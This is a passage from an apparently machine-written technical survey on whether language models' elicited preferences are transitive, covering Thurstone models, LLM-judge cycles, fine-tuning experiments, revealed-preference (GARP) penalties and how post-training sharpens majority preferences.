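where $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability, much like the logistic function.

A Thurstone model can't produce a majority cycle, because the option with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time. But Mazeika and colleagues let each option have its own standard deviation, so their model can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

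Suppose someone chooses among $20, $10 and a second-hand novel. The money's value to them hardly changes, but the novel's value depends a lot on their mood.

| Option | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A: $20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B: $10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: novel | 0 | 3 |

A beats B in 92% of choices, B beats C in 63%, and A beats C in 74%. The majority choices follow the order A, B, C, so weak stochastic transitivity holds. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C at least 92% of the time, so it fails by 18 points. The shortfall comes from the large standard deviation of C, the novel, which pulls every comparison with it towards 50%.

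If we asked this person each question once, and their mood changed between questions, the three answers would form a cycle 17% of the time. So a researcher could find the same preferences perfectly transitive by looking at majorities, fairly cyclic by looking at single answers, or in clear violation of transitivity by looking at the sizes of the majorities.

To check their fitted model, Mazeika and colleagues record only which option the language model chose more often in each pair, then count how many of these majority choices the utilities predict. Zhou and Ackerman's accuracy figures also depend only on which option wins. Neither result could reveal a shortfall like the one in the example.

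*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* presents its results as evidence against any single ranking with noise, and counts Thurstone models among those that must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But Thurstone models must satisfy it only if the noise has the same distribution for every option. The results rule out the Bradley-Terry model and a Thurstone model with equal standard deviations, but not the version that Mazeika and colleagues used.

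We can separate the two explanations by looking for majority cycles, which several rankings can produce and unequal standard deviations can't. In the paper's example, GPT-OSS was asked whom the car should hit, and it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. So unequal standard deviations can't explain all of the inconsistency. But the average shortfall combines cycles like this one with milder violations, so we can't use it to work out how much of the inconsistency each explanation accounts for. To compare them directly, we could fit both models to the same choices and see which predicts new pairs better.

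Besides testing transitivity, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't affect the choice between the original pair, but it changed the odds in every model, often by a lot. They conclude that a model's ordering of the options is fairly stable while the intensity of its preferences is not, and that the instability matters mainly when two options are close. This fits the pattern in the earlier results.

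### Close options, averaging and the order of the options

The studies also used different sets of options. Triples drawn from kayaks and asteroid strikes rarely contain a hard choice, whereas 50 jokes probably contain many. Xu and colleagues found this effect with a single judge, GPT-4-Turbo, whose choices formed cycles twice as often when it compared three similar models as when it compared three clearly different ones. A cycle rate therefore depends on both the model and the options, so a rate of 1% on one set doesn't contradict a rate of 8% on another.

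Averaging also makes a large difference. It usually hides cycles, as when the judge's cycles on individual instructions disappeared from the overall comparison of 20 models. It can also create them if the averaged answers come from different rankings, as with the advisor who teaches in three buildings. Asking the same question many times removes randomness in the answers, but it doesn't remove a consistent oddity, such as an odd preference a model might have about Denver.

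All these researchers were careful about the order in which they presented the options, because models can be extremely sensitive to it. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical portfolios labelled with letters. An unbiased model would choose each letter half the time, but nine of the 12 almost always chose the same one.

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" in either order, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues regard this habit as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference. With this averaging, the fitted utilities predicted new choices much better, which the researchers take as strong evidence for their view. We would expect the same improvement if the models simply had a bias toward one answer that showed up whenever a preference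 was weak, because averaging would cancel that bias too.

The distinction is important to anyone who relies on a model's choices, though it matters little for measuring the model's values. A user normally asks a question once, with the options in one order. If three options are nearly equal and the model favours whichever comes first, its answers can form the same cycle as in the earlier three-prompt example, while the averaged data would show three ties.

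### Whether the elicited preferences guide anything else

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' consistent answers to "A or B?" carry over to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

In a harder test, Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered.

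| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their essays, although they could clearly write better when asked to and wrote worse when success would cause harm. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing.

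The two results are compatible. A question about which painting to save still asks the model to choose, even if it doesn't list the options, whereas in the writing tasks the model would have had to treat the outcome as a reason to work harder. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of goals that motivate a model in other settings. They tested only one sort of incentive and left out the latest frontier models because of the cost, so larger or differently trained models might respond to incentives. For now, a low cycle rate is best understood as a measure of how a model answers questions that ask it to choose.

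### Why these results don't identify a cause

Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, after their training was complete. Models with higher MMLU scores had fewer cycles in their preferences, but the models also differed in size, training data, age and the methods used after pretraining. Any of these could have made the larger models more consistent. The researchers hypothesize that the preferences of large models resemble one another because the models share pretraining text.

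A model can also have a low cycle rate without preferences that came from human feedback, or without any values at all. If a model always picked the outcome with the shorter description, its choices would never form a cycle, apart from ties. The same is true of a model that applied a formula to two numbers or preferred to save more lives, and it could have learned either habit from ordinary text.

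The factual tasks suggest that knowledge is one likely source of transitivity. A model that knows the population of every city will compare cities transitively even if it was never trained on preferences. Qwen 3.6 came very close to this on city populations, where its excess shortfall was only 0.02 percentage points. On the moral dilemmas, its excess was 8.6 points, one of the largest in the study. Both sets of answers came from the same trained network, so its training did not make its choices consistent on every task.

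## Tests of whether training changes transitivity

The models in the previous section differed in many ways. A better test is to train copies of one model on different data and compare their choices. The copies have the same size and pretraining, so these factors can't explain a difference in their choices. Two experiments of this kind used LLM judges.

### Removing cycles from the training data

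In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge responses as a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, does. They collected responses to AlpacaEval questions from 14 language models and had the large model compare every pair in both orders. They trained one copy of the small model on all the verdicts. For another copy, they first found groups of responses linked by cycles, ranked the responses within each group by number of wins, and dropped the verdicts that disagreed with the ranking. About 80% of the verdicts remained.

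They tested the judges on answers from seven other models. For each question, they drew an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner. If a judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, they counted the pair as a tie and drew arrows both ways. A group of three or more answers counts as non-transitive if we can get from any of them to any other by following arrows, unless every pair in the group is tied. The score is the share of answers in such groups.

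This measure is much stricter than a count of cyclic triples. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. Only five of the 35 triples form a cycle, but all seven responses belong to one group, so the score is 100%. If the judge instead ties those two, no triple forms a cycle, but the score is still 100%. A judge that decided each pair with one coin flip would average 96%. But a judge that always picked whichever response was shown first would get a perfect 0%, because all its verdicts would count as ties.

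The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

| Judge | Responses in non-transitive groups |
|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 82% |
| Fine-tuned on all verdicts | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on a random 80% of verdicts | 60% |
| Fine-tuned on the filtered verdicts | 47% |
| Large model that supplied the verdicts | 68% |

Each fine-tuned judge in the table had trained on the same questions, with different answers. When the researchers tested every judge on all five sets, filtering lowered the average from 64.28% to 50.50%. Dropping verdicts at random had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which verdicts they dropped. This is good evidence that more consistent training data can make a judge's choices more consistent.

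Removing cycles may be only part of the reason. When the large model's verdict on a pair depended on the order of the answers, at most one of its two verdicts could match the ranking, so the filter always dropped at least one. The small model was therefore trained on fewer examples of order bias as well as fewer cycles. Order bias creates ties, and a single tie can put seven responses into a non-transitive group, so reducing order bias could lower the score by itself.

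Training on all the verdicts, before any filtering, produced the larger fall in the score, from 82% to 60%. That was below the 68% scored by the large model that supplied the verdicts. The small model's choices became more transitive even though it learned to imitate verdicts on pairs and never fitted a scalar reward to each response.

### Repairing damaged data

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of the labels at random. They repaired the damaged data by ranking the summaries of each text by wins minus losses and writing out the comparisons the ranking implied. They trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the damaged and the repaired data.

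The transitivity score is the percentage of randomly drawn five-item sets that contain no cycle. A judge that chose at random would score 12%. If a judge compares every pair, a score of 81% means that between 2% and 9% of triples are cyclic, because each five-item set with a cycle has one to five cyclic triples out of ten.

| Training data | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
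|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
| Damaged | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Repaired | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

Here too, most of the gain came from training on inconsistent data. The damaged data scored only 87.6% on the same measure, so the model became more consistent than the comparisons it learned from. That makes sense if the model mostly learned what good summaries have in common, because random flips have no pattern it could apply to new summaries. The model also became much less sensitive to order.

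The repair added another 3.5 points, but it also more than doubled the number of comparisons, from 14,800 to 30,900. Without a control of equal size, we can't tell how much of the gain came from consistency and how much from extra examples. We also can't learn from this experiment what training does to real preference cycles, because the researchers created most of the inconsistency themselves by flipping labels. Before that, 98.4% of the sets had no cycle, but there were only about six comparisons per text, so few cycles could have appeared.

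### Whether the removed cycles were noise

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the view that cycles in a judge's verdicts are mistakes if removing them improves its results. They had GPT-4o compare ten responses to each problem in two benchmarks and found at least one cycle in 64% of the coding problems and 38% of the mathematics problems. Cycles are rarer than these figures suggest, because ten responses form 120 triples and one cyclic triple is enough for a problem to count. If cycles occurred independently across triples, a rate below 1% per triple would produce the 64%.

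Their method looks for the weakest set of verdicts whose removal breaks every cycle, then ranks the answers using the remaining verdicts. To test it, they had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question in five benchmarks and used various judges to pick the best answer to each question. The table shows the average score of the chosen answers.

| Judge | All verdicts | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
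| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small judges combined | 54.9 | 56.1 |

Removing cycles helped every judge. Hu and colleagues also prove that, with enough judges, the method very probably recovers the true order of the responses. But the proof assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that each judge's verdicts differ from it only by random error, so it can't be evidence that cycles are errors.

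The assumption is reasonable for four of the five benchmarks. Answers to coding and mathematics problems are right or wrong, so a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made a mistake. AlpacaEval, the exception, consists of open-ended requests, and gains on it ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points.

Even on open-ended requests, a gain wouldn't prove that the cycles were noise. Picking one answer out of ten requires some way of breaking cycles, whether or not they are real. The researchers rank each response by how many others it beats, directly or through a chain. Every response in a cycle beats the same set, so if the researchers didn't first drop the weakest verdicts, these responses would tie and the choice among them would be arbitrary. Dropping those verdicts is better than choosing arbitrarily, even when most people really do have cyclic preferences.

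Agreement with people is also a poor guide. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, filtering raised agreement from 66.5% to 67.1%, but the human labels covered only two responses per question, so they couldn't contain a cycle. *Aligning with Logic* deliberately flipped a tenth of the labels, yet its repair left agreement with people almost unchanged. A more direct test would be to collect fresh judgments of the triples that formed cycles. As judgments accumulate, cycles caused by noise should disappear, while real ones should remain.

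### Training toward a utility function

Developers could also reward consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that are zero exactly when some utility function can explain a model's choices. One of these penalties uses shopping decisions. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a model spends $10 on four apples and two pears. The prices then swap, and it spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the model has preferred each basket to the other when it could have bought either.

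The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including cycles that run through many purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some reasonable utility function. We can measure how badly purchases violate GARP by shrinking the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. In the example, we have to shrink them to 80% of their original size, so the penalty is 20%.

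Developers can compute the penalty from the model's own answers, without human labels. But Andrews stresses that a consistent model can still have terrible goals. The penalty is the same for any utility function, so developers would still need other training to make the model useful or safe.

Some evidence that Andrews reviews suggests models can become more coherent without a penalty of this kind. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast events, and its probabilities became more consistent with each other even though the reward depended only on the outcomes. The true probabilities of events are consistent, so a model that gets closer to them also becomes more coherent, but preferences between, say, two jokes have no comparable standard.

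Andrews also discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on the budget measure. Those tests offered only two goods at a time, and in that case choices that are consistent in pairs can't form a longer cycle. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about transitivity across three or more choices.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) warn in *GARP-EFM* that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, that developers would have to decide how much weight to give it, and that the budget measure is sensitive to the design of the test. They instead trained a forecasting model, Amazon's Chronos-2, on the purchases of 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. After this training, the model predicted real people's choices better, with errors 31% smaller for the next choice and 17–18% smaller over longer periods, although only 20 of the 154 people satisfied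 GARP themselves. Chronos-2 predicts numbers and isn't a language model, and forecasting other people's choices better is different from having consistent preferences of its own.

### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model built from it would test the claim more directly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) include one such pair, GLM-4.5 Base and GLM-4.5 Hybrid, in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from worst to best. One set runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death.

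As the outcome improves, a model should choose it over a fixed alternative at least as often as before. The researchers call this strict monotonicity. A model fails on an alternative if its rate of choosing the outcome falls at any of the six steps.

| Model | Strict monotonicity | Clear upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
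| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning on | 70.7% | 75.8% |

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* suggest that more post-training makes models more coherent. The first column seems to support this, but it measures monotonicity, and a model can fail that test without having cyclic preferences. Suppose a model chooses a happy person over the alligator 90% of the time and a very happy person over the alligator 85% of the time. It fails the monotonicity test, but it prefers both people to the alligator, so there is no cycle. If it also prefers the very happy person to the happy one, it violates only strong stochastic transitivity. A cycle would require the rate to fall from above 50% to below it.

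A model can also pass without having any preferences. A model that always answered "A" would choose the outcome 50% of the time at every step, and a flat line passes. A model that never gives up the alligator also passes. Chat models often answer the same way every time, which produces flat lines and sudden jumps. The researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. If those probabilities went into the test directly, they would vary more smoothly, and a dip of a fraction of a point would be enough for the model to fail.

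The base model's choices don't look erratic in the paper's other results, where a curve that moves in only one direction explains 96% of the variation. Ajayi and colleagues write in an appendix that the trend was strong but reversed, with the base model preferring the worse outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, because they describe the test behind it as counting only upward trends. Neither direction would be evidence of preference cycles. If the trend was reversed, the model was probably misreading the question, and a reversed ranking is still transitive. If the trend was upward, the failures were mostly small dips.

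The base model may have misread the prompt, which asks which state of the world it would prefer and tells it to answer only "A" or "B". A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. It continues the text, and the letter it gives the highest probability may have little to do with which outcome it would favour in another format. The researchers could have checked this by asking it to choose between two versions of the same outcome, which the hybrid did correctly 98.6% of the time, but they couldn't get the hardware to run that test on the base model.

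Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to preference training, because post-training includes many other stages. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues provide a rough comparison more specific to DPO by testing Zephyr-7B-beta and a Mistral-7B model on three tasks. Hugging Face built Zephyr from the pretrained Mistral-7B using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO.

| Task | Mistral-7B, sets of five without a cycle | Zephyr-7B-beta |
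|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| Relevance of documents | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| Order of events | 95.9% | 93.5% |

Zephyr was less transitive on two of the tasks and slightly more transitive on the third. This isn't a clean before-and-after test, because the Mistral model may also have been fine-tuned. But the results don't support the idea that DPO makes choices more transitive.

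Some developers of open models, including OLMo's, release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Researchers could ask every copy the same choice questions, with a few worked examples so that the base model follows the format, and count majority cycles. If training on a single score makes preferences more transitive, cycles should decline at the stage that uses the score, and by more than after ordinary fine-tuning.

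### Sharper preferences

Training can also reduce cycles in a model's answers without changing which option it prefers in any pair. A model trained on annotators' answers to choice questions can give the majority answer more often than the annotators did. With a neutral reference policy and β = 0.2, an answer that annotators chose 60% of the time is one the model gives 88% of the time. The table shows how often three answers, one for each pair, form a cycle at the annotators' rates and after training.

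| Annotators' preferences | Cycles at these rates | Cycles after training |
|---|---|---|
| A over B 60%, B over C 60%, A over C 69% | 22% | 3% |
| A over B 60%, B over C 60%, C over A 60% | 28% | 69% |

In the top row, the majorities were transitive from the start, and training only made the answers less random. A researcher who asked each question once would see far fewer cycles after training. In the bottom row, the same reduction in randomness turned a weak cycle into a strong one. Researchers have to ask each question many times and compare the majorities before and after training to tell whether preferences became more consistent or only less random.

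Sharpening could also explain part of the improvement in the LLM judges, even though Yu and colleagues took each judge's most likely verdict. A bias towards the first position can outweigh a slight preference for the better answer, but not a strong one. So a judge with sharper preferences more often gives the same verdict in both orders, which leads to fewer ties and smaller non-transitive groups.

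There is good evidence that post-training makes a model favor the majority's preference more strongly than its training data does. In the extreme case, called preference collapse, the model almost never expresses the minority's preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. Every run began with supervised fine-tuning, and some continued with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer) or both.

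All five training sequences exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered by the training data. If 70% of the training answers came from one group, for example, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. The effect was strong after supervised fine-tuning alone and after sequences ending with DPO, and weakest after sequences ending with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning uses no scalar reward, so the effect doesn't depend on one. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

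The same team tried to undo preferences that the models had already learned. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought every model back to an even split. DPO on balanced data changed the models' preferences little, and stronger original preferences took more opposing answers to cancel. The DPO result fits the closed-form solution described earlier, because balanced comparisons add nothing to the reference policy's preferences. A cycle in the reference policy might survive DPO in the same way, but the experiment measured agreement with groups, not transitivity.

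### Testing models trained without a single score

If a single score makes a model's choices transitive, models trained without one should have more cycles. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reported in March that no study had run revealed-preference tests such as GARP on models trained with Nash learning or similar methods. Rawat considers it an open question whether such models choose consistently. He also warns that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the subject and the model version, so they describe a particular trained system and don't show that it has a stable utility function.

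The most useful test would train two copies of one model on the same feedback, one with a Bradley-Terry reward and one with a Nash method, and then ask both the same choice questions. The copies should receive the same number of new samples in each round, for the reasons given in the Nash learning section. Some of the feedback should come from choice questions where people's preferences are known to be cyclic. As the three-prompt example showed, a Bradley-Terry reward can teach a cycle across separate prompts as well as a Nash method can, so both copies might learn it. If both do, the single score would not be what makes choices transitive.
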